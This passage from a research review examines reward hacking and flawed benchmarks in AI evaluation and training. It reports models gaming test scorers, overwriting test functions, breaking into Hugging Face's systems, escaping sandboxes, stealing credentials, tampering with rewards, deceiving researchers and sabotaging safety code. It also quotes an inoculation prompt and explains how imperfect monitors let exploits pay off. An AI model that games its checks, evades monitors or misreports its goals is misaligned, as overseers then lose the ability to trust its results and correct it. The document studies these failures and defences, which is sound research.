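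Longer runs gave agents more chances to go wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 reached an average speed-up of 3.37 when given two hours and 3.24 when given eight, though the decline could easily be noise because the standard error of the two-hour result was 0.98. *InferenceBench* attributes the decline partly to more failed runs and more runs flagged for exploitation.

Exploitation also makes it harder to measure what models can do. NIST reports that Scale AI, a company that tests models, caught models using search tools to look up benchmark answers. Blocking Hugging Face, a website that hosts many benchmarks, lowered the models' performance by about 15%. Roth and colleagues cite a finding by METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, that o3 exploited the scoring in 30% of its runs on a set of AI research tasks.

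METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The Decoder reports that cheating compromised METR's study of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's June 2026 estimate was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the attempts in which the model cheated.

The way cheating is counted can change a model's measured time horizon, which is the task length at which its success rate is 50%. Suppose a model makes 20 attempts at tasks of a certain length, succeeding honestly in eight, cheating in six and failing in six. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if the cheating attempts are left out, and 70% if they count as successes. These tasks are therefore beyond the model's horizon on the first count and within it on the other two. None of the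 three is clearly right, because a model that cheated might have been able to do the task honestly if there had been no shortcut.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face's systems. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Phan and colleagues note that reward gaming contributed to the incident.

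### Errors found long after release

Widely used benchmarks are a useful test of the second claim because their flaws have had years to come to light. SWE-bench Verified gives models bugs to repair in real software and runs tests on each repair. OpenAI published it in 2024, after software developers had screened the problems for unfair tests. According to NIST, users later discovered that agents were searching the git history for information about the future state of the code. This flaw rewarded copied work, and people noticed it because agents had started to exploit it.

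OpenAI's audit in February 2026 found a different kind of error, tests that rejected correct solutions. It examined 138 problems that models often failed and concluded that at least 59.4% of them had such tests. That is about 82 problems, or roughly 16% of the 500 in the set. Those who screened the problems before release had either missed these errors or not considered them serious enough to remove.

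Optimisation exposes flaws that raise the score, but a test that rejects correct code only lowers it, and a low score could just mean that the problem is hard. While models were weak, their failures on these problems looked like any others. The failures became suspicious once models could solve most of the set but kept failing the same problems. People needed capable models to notice the flaw, as the second claim would suggest, but no model had to exploit anything.

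For its audit, OpenAI chose problems that models often failed. Problems whose tests accept wrong solutions tend to show up as successes, so the audit would mostly miss them. An auditor would have to read a sample of the passing solutions to find them.

A test that rejects correct answers can also push a model towards exploitation. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues changed one test in each of their coding problems so that it expected a wrong result. A correct solution fails that test, so a model can pass every test only by writing code that gives the wrong answer for that case. The easier version of these tasks produced some of the highest exploit rates in their study. Developers who train a model on problems with such errors reward it for special-casing the tests and penalise it for solving the problem.

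Mathematics benchmarks have similar trouble, even though their answers seem easier to check. In June 2026, the research institute Epoch AI published a corrected version of FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, that addressed errors in 42% of them. If the recorded answer to a problem is wrong, a model that solves it correctly gets no credit. A model can score only by reaching the same wrong answer or by finding the recorded one. Strong optimisation for correct mathematics would therefore not expose the error through a high score. To find it, someone would have to check the answers from a capable model that were marked wrong.

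## Searching for specification flaws before deployment

Flaws in a benchmark can go unnoticed for years if people wait for models to run into them. Designers can instead look for flaws by focusing tests on the cases where a system is most likely to go wrong.

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) measured how much directed testing improves on random testing. They trained agents to drive a simulated car around randomly generated tracks and to keep a simulated human body on its feet. An agent failed if the car hit a wall or the body fell over. A random tester draws a track or a starting posture, runs the agent, and repeats this until the agent fails. The directed tester first trains a neural network to predict, from the track or starting posture, how likely the agent is to fail. It then draws many tracks or postures, runs the agent only on the one with the highest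 predicted risk, and repeats this with new draws until the agent fails.

The network needs examples of failure to learn from, but the finished agents hardly ever failed. Uesato and colleagues therefore used records from earlier in training, when the agents failed far more often.

The median driving agent took about 1,000 random episodes to hit a wall, but only 5 directed ones. The median agent controlling a simulated body took 110,000 random episodes to fall, but only 33 directed ones. That agent's whole training had taken fewer than 300,000 episodes, and someone who tested it on 100,000 random ones would still have a 40% chance of seeing no fall. Finding a fall took 77 hours on average with random testing and 6 minutes with directed testing, plus 70 minutes to train the network that directed testing used.

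A directed search exaggerates how often an agent fails, because it picks the hardest cases. Testers can correct for this by reducing each failure's weight in proportion to how much the search over-sampled its starting condition. Suppose that 1% of tracks are difficult, the agent crashes on 8% of these and on no others, and a search runs half of its 1,000 tests on difficult tracks. The search finds about 40 crashes. Difficult tracks came up 50 times as often as usual, so each crash counts as a fiftieth, and the estimate is 0.8 crashes per 1,000 tracks, which matches the true rate. Testing 1,000 random tracks would probably produce one crash or none. With this correction, Uesato and colleagues needed 15,000 episodes to estimate the simulated body's failure rate reliably to within a factor of three, compared with 510,000 for random testing.

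These agents failed through lack of skill, since both rewards already favoured agents that didn't crash or fall. Flaws in a reward are harder to find this way. The method assumes that weaker versions of an agent fail in ways related to the final version's failures, which isn't true of the car that stopped merging. Agents with small networks merged, so their records would contain few or no parked cars for the predictor to learn from. The tester also needs a way to recognise failure without relying on the proxy, because the parked car scores well on it.

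### Forecasting failures from a small sample

People who test language models also see few failures, because they try only hundreds or thousands of queries, while users send a deployed model billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use near misses in the small sample to estimate failures in a larger one.

An ordinary test records whether the model's answer to a query was harmful. Jones and colleagues measured the probability that a query produces a harmful answer, which they call its elicitation probability. A query that the model refuses 9,999 times in 10,000 would almost certainly pass an ordinary test, but its elicitation probability is 0.01%. The highest elicitation probability in a set of queries tends to rise as the set grows, and it does so fairly regularly. To use this, Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score

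−log(−log p)

and take the ten highest scores in the sample. They then fit a straight line that relates a score to the logarithm of the number of queries it takes to find one that high. Extending the line gives a forecast for a larger set. The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with records such as the highest flood in a century.

Suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in a million (10⁻⁶), and one in 1,000 has at least one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The exponent has shrunk by a third. If it shrinks by another third with every tenfold increase in queries, the worst of 10,000 queries should produce a harmful answer about once in 460 attempts, and the worst of 100,000 about once in 60. A tester could make this forecast without having seen a harmful answer, if they could measure such small probabilities.

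Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude models from 2024. When they used a sample of 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% were that close. Forecasts that are too low are dangerous because they give developers false confidence. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

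Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence, which the researchers could compute directly from the model. To measure the probability that the model would give any useful instructions, they had to sample 100 to 500 answers per query. In a smaller test of this second kind, the method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the worst query would succeed in more than half of its attempts.

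The method gives some warning of a rare failure without any optimisation, so it is evidence against the second claim for failures that already have a small probability. But the testers had to decide in advance which behaviour to measure. The forecast also depends on later queries coming from the same source as the test queries and on the model staying the same, but attackers adapt and further training changes the model.

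Developers could instead optimise inputs directly to produce bad behaviour. Jones and colleagues object that this can find failures too rare to occur in use, and can miss others when the optimiser searches the wrong kind of input or gets stuck. The first objection is weaker if developers plan to train the model further, since training can make a very rare output common.

### Checking a reward against the starting policy

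In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to predict, before running any training, which failures it would make more common. They studied Robometer, a reward model that scores a robot's performance from camera images and a written instruction. In one task, a simulated robot arm had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, but it sometimes opened the upper drawer instead, which they call a wrong-object failure.

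Training against Robometer raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points and the rate of wrong-object failures by 10.9 points. Training on the simulator's record of whether the task was complete raised success by 13.9 points and left wrong-object failures about the same. Developers usually check that a reward model separates successes from failures and that success rises during training. Robometer passed both checks. Given a random success and a random failure, it scored the success higher 85% of the time. When the failure was a wrong-object failure, this fell to 54%, little better than chance. The overall figure hid the problem because most failures were attempts that made no progress, and Robometer scored those low.

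The explanation uses the earlier formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, which multiplies the starting probability of each execution, or attempt at the task, by exp(r/β), where r is its reward. Under light pressure β is large, and exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β. If a kind of outcome has an average reward of r₁ and all executions together have an average of r₀, the frequency of that outcome changes by a factor of roughly

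1 + (r₁ − r₀)/β

It therefore becomes more common exactly when its average reward is above the general average, even if successes score higher still.

For the drawer task, Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 for all executions, so the other failures must have averaged about 0.18. If every execution received the average score for its kind and β were 0.5, the full formula would raise successes from 17% to 30% of executions and wrong-object failures from 14% to 23%, and the other failures would become less common. The changes in training were close to these.

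Under strong optimisation pressure, average scores matter less than which outcomes score highest. In some of Luo and colleagues' runs, wrong-object failures scored highest, so they came to dominate and the success rate fell.

In a second task, the robot had to stack a red cube on a block while a decoy cube stood nearby. The starting policy chose a cube by its position, so stacks with the wrong cube replaced stacks with the right one. Luo and colleagues therefore compared the scores of wrong stacks with those of correct stacks, rather than with the overall average. Robometer scored stacks higher when the cube came from the second position, whichever cube it was. With a similar-coloured decoy, the rule predicted trouble only when the decoy was in that position.

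The table shows all nine studies in which Luo and colleagues tried the check. The "re-rendered" reward is their repair. The policy with earlier training had already learned from both Robometer and a second reward model, RoboReward-8B.

| Task and reward | Predicted change in wrong-object failures | Rate before training | Rate after training | Prediction made before training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
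| Drawer, Robometer | Rise | 14% | 25% | No |
| Drawer, policy with earlier training, Robometer | Rise | 17% | 20% | No |
| Drawer, RoboReward-8B | Rise | 14% | 26% | Yes |
| Drawer, Robometer's published training method | Rise | 14% | 25% | Yes |
| Drawer, re-rendered Robometer | No rise | 14% | 16% | Yes |
| Stacking, target first, near-red decoy, Robometer | Rise | 20% | 69% | Yes |
| Stacking, target second, near-red decoy, Robometer | No rise | 18% | 0% | Yes |
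| Stacking, target first, near-red or blue decoy, Robometer | No rise | 18% | 0% | Yes |
| Stacking, target first, near-red decoy, re-rendered Robometer | No rise | 20% | 0% | Yes |

All nine predictions held, and seven were made before training. The rise from 14% to 16% was no larger than under the simulator's own reward. The check needed between 120 and 512 executions of the starting policy, while a single training run used 5,040. However, the studies overlap heavily, because they cover two tasks and all but one use some form of Robometer. The tester must also know which outcomes compete. When the target was in the second position, wrong stacks probably still scored above the general average, because executions that left no stack pulled that average down. If so, the drawer version of the rule would have predicted more wrong stacks, but their rate fell to zero.

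The repair removes the score the robot earns for moving the wrong object. After each execution, the simulator returns every object not named in the instruction to its original place, renders the images again and gives them to Robometer. In the stacking arrangement where wrong stacks had reached 69%, training on this reward eliminated them and raised success from 19% to 82%. A simpler rule, giving no reward whenever an unnamed object moved, failed on the drawer task because successful attempts also nudged the other drawers. The benefit carried over to a real robot arm. The starting policy opened the wrong drawer in 8% of trials, compared with 24% after Robometer training and 11% after training on the repaired reward.

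These results weaken the second claim for this kind of flaw. The starting policy already opened the wrong drawer in 14% of its executions, and scoring a few hundred executions was enough to predict that training would make this worse. Finding the flaw did not require optimisation pressure, and someone who watched only the success rate during training could still have missed it, because that rate went up. But the check works only if someone thinks to label the executions that open the wrong drawer. Luo and colleagues knew to look for this fault because Robometer's developers had already reported it in another reward model.

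### Failures that the starting policy rarely or never shows

The check cannot flag a failure that never occurs in the starting policy's executions, because there is nothing to score. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that full training also creates new behaviour, which their formula does not cover.

An experiment with Qwen3-4B, a small open model, shows how easily a few hundred samples can miss a serious exploit. Researchers gave the model programming problems and told it that a function called run_tests() would check its solution, but not that it could replace this function by writing its own version. Before training, the model used or tried to use this loophole in only 0.09% of its answers, so a sample of 512 answers would have had about a 37% chance of including at least one attempt. Within about 80 to 100 training steps, the model learned the exploit in every run. The trained models used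 it on 79% of test problems, and on another 14% they solved the problem correctly but replaced the tests anyway.

Deng and colleagues used the same loophole to develop their simulator for predicting when exploitation takes over. Using data from ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, it predicted the onset for a 4-billion-parameter model with less than half the error of an estimate from five real runs of the larger model. Exploitation took over sooner when the model made more attempts per problem, because it had more chances to find the loophole. It also took over sooner when training moved from easy problems to hard ones. This ordering is common, but it may leave few legitimate successes to compete with the exploit late in training.

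In another of their environments, a program earned full reward if it passed a few example tests printed in the prompt. Among the programs that passed only those tests, ones with the expected answers written into them were at first much rarer than genuine but incorrect attempts. During training, the programs with written-in answers came to dominate. Both kinds earned the same reward, so a rule based on average reward could not have distinguished them.

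### Using training as the search

In large training runs, developers often find flaws by watching what the model exploits. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes training groups of cooperating AI agents in environments that the developers had audited before launch. It says "the real test came during training", when increasingly capable agents tried to maximise the reward. During the run, the developers made 305 fixes across 114 collections of environment code. One public environment had revealed the names of hidden tests in its feedback, and another had left the published repair in the git history. Other faults, such as problems with empty descriptions, had nothing to do with cheating.

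This supports the second claim better than most case reports do, because training exposed flaws in environments that people had already reviewed. The evidence would be stronger if it showed how many flaws the audits caught and how many of the 305 fixes dealt with exploits.

Some of these flaws also recur. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes early training runs in which models took repairs from git history and copied finished code from a folder of build files. The developers removed both sources and protected the test files. A reviewer who has heard of such leaks can check for them in a new environment without training anything, so a checklist may be enough to find a flaw that was first discovered through strong optimisation.

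Searching for flaws through training also requires somebody to read the records, which can be enormous. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, used an AI agent to search its test records for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems. The search missed a set of records from tests with internet access. When the company scanned those later, it found another incident, which had happened in January 2026 and had been on file for months. It then widened the search to about 481 million records.

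### What learning to cheat does to a model

Training that exposes a flaw also rewards the model for exploiting it. In two studies, Anthropic examined what else a model learns when this happens.

The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes the first study, from November 2025, in which researchers gave a pretrained model hints about how to manipulate its rewards and then trained it in real programming environments. The model learned to cheat, as expected, but it also began to deceive people, although nobody had trained it to. When someone asked about its goals, it reasoned privately that it wanted to hack Anthropic's servers and should hide this, then claimed it wanted to help people. When researchers asked for help with the code for the safety study itself, it deliberately wrote a weak tool for detecting misalignment. Further training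 on human feedback corrected its behaviour in conversation but not in programming work.

In *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) studied what a full-scale training run might produce if developers made little effort to prevent cheating. They trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 of Anthropic's production environments they knew were exploitable, and called it Hacker-Opus. In simulated security tests, it broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key. In one test, it did this even after describing the target as real. It would also tamper with its own reward and give advice on biological weapons when this would satisfy a grader. The model they started from never made an unauthorised attack.

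Hacker-Opus behaved well when there was no clear grader or when misconduct earned no reward. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, it was no worse than the regular Opus on such tasks and refused to help with a terrorist plot. Anthropic could get it to do such things by telling it that it would be graded and making a grader clearly visible.

Both studies found that cheating can spread to much worse conduct and that this conduct depends on context, but they differ on how far it spreads. The 2025 model sabotaged safety research and talked about harmful goals of its own. Qi and colleagues found no evidence that Hacker-Opus sabotaged research, tried to preserve itself, or was interested in reward beyond the task at hand. The relevant context was programming for the 2025 model and the presence of a grader for Hacker-Opus. The studies used different models and environments, and the hints in the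 first study may also have mattered, so we can't tell from the comparison which difference was responsible.

Astral Codex Ten suggests one explanation based on earlier research, in which training a model to write insecure code made it malicious in general. The effect did not appear when the user had a harmless reason for wanting the code, such as a cybersecurity class. Hacker-Opus may similarly have treated cheating as part of passing its training, and so had no need to see itself as a villain. This is speculation, but the next experiments, on permission to cheat, fit it fairly well.

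The narrower pattern is still dangerous and may be harder to detect. Qi and colleagues report that ordinary behavioural tests gave little sign that Hacker-Opus was misaligned. Testers would have to include a visible grader, so they would need to know beforehand what triggers the misconduct. A sensible precaution is to search for exploits with a model that won't be deployed, and to train the real one only after fixing the flaws found.

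Teaching a model good principles first does not seem to make exploitable environments safe. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained versions of the open model gpt-oss-20b to follow a set of rules, including never to game an evaluation. They then trained these versions and the original model in exploitable programming environments. The original model's rate of cheating on coding problems with impossible tests rose from 3% to 38%. The models with the extra rules also learned to cheat, even when the researchers kept rewarding them for following the rules. Their cheating was harder for automatic monitors to catch. The rules did have some lasting effect, since these models still cheated less than the original on short written tasks unlike those in training.

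### Permission, penalties and screening

Because repairing every exploit is difficult, researchers have tried to limit what a model learns from the ones that remain. In inoculation prompting, developers tell the model during training that exploiting the reward is allowed, then remove that statement at deployment. The idea is that if cheating is allowed, the model won't learn to associate it with lying or sabotage.

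*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) gives examples of such prompts. The most permissive prompt includes the request "Please reward hack whenever you get the opportunity" and an explanation that this helps the developers understand their environments. The harshest prompt adds a statement that only dangerously misaligned AI systems would use such tricks.

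In Anthropic's 2025 study, prompts that permitted cheating greatly reduced the wider misconduct, while strict warnings made it much worse. The Decoder explains that a model that cheats after a warning has learned to cross a moral boundary, and that permission removes this boundary. Anthropic was already using such prompts in training Claude, as a precaution against exploits that nobody had noticed.

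Permission leaves the flaw in the reward, so the model keeps exploiting it during training. The experiment with Qwen3-4B tested whether the model stops once the permission is removed. Inoculation prompts gave only modest protection. In some runs the model rarely cheated without the prompt, while in others it learned the exploit almost completely. The prompt that protected best also reduced programming performance the most. The researchers did not test whether permission reduced other kinds of misconduct, so these findings do not contradict Anthropic's result.

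Permission to reward hack may need to be in the prompt. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) instead trained a model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, but the model still became misaligned once it learned to cheat. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common remedies can hide misalignment so that it appears only in particular contexts. A developer who tested an inoculated model only in ordinary conversation might miss it.

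The Qwen researchers also tried two remedies that rely on a monitor to detect exploits. A penalty lowers the reward of any answer the monitor flags, while screening removes the answer from training. With a perfect monitor, both worked. The model cheated on about 0% of test problems after training with penalties and 0.9% after training with screening, and it solved more problems than a model trained without the loophole. Screening may have worked slightly less well because it kept answers that solved the problem but also replaced the tests, and such answers became more common during training.

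Building a perfect monitor requires knowing exactly what the exploit looks like, and a designer who knew that could usually repair the tests. Evaluating the method with less accurate monitors is therefore more realistic. When the researchers made 10% of the monitor's verdicts wrong, one of three runs with penalties failed, and the average rate of cheating was 15%.

The size of the penalty helps to explain why. A correct answer earned 3.5 points, of which 0.5 was for using the right format. A wrong answer in the right format earned 0.5. The penalty was 3 points, so an exploit earned 0.5 if the monitor caught it and 3.5 if it didn't. If the monitor misses one exploit in ten, the average is

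0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

An exploit still earns more on average than an honest wrong answer, so training still favours exploits on hard problems. A penalty above about 3.33 points would reverse this, but a larger penalty also does more harm when the monitor flags an honest answer by mistake.

Accuracy alone did not determine how well a monitor worked. A simple classifier that read the model's internal activity was right only about 80% of the time, yet none of its runs with penalties learned the exploit. A language model that judged the answers was only about 50% accurate during training, but it caught roughly 85% to 95% of the exploits. Penalties based on its verdicts gave some protection but considerably reduced programming performance. With screening, two of its three runs learned to cheat. These comparisons are rough because each method had only three runs.

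Penalising the visible signs of an exploit can also teach a model to hide it. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) tests an alternative that tries to confine unwanted behaviour to one part of the network and then remove it. The researchers chose six toy environments in which penalties failed to suppress a version of the exploit that a detector couldn't flag, alongside one that it could. The new method mostly reduced cheating to zero, but in an addition task the result depended on which version the detector could flag. When the researchers swapped the two, the model still cheated about 60% of the time.
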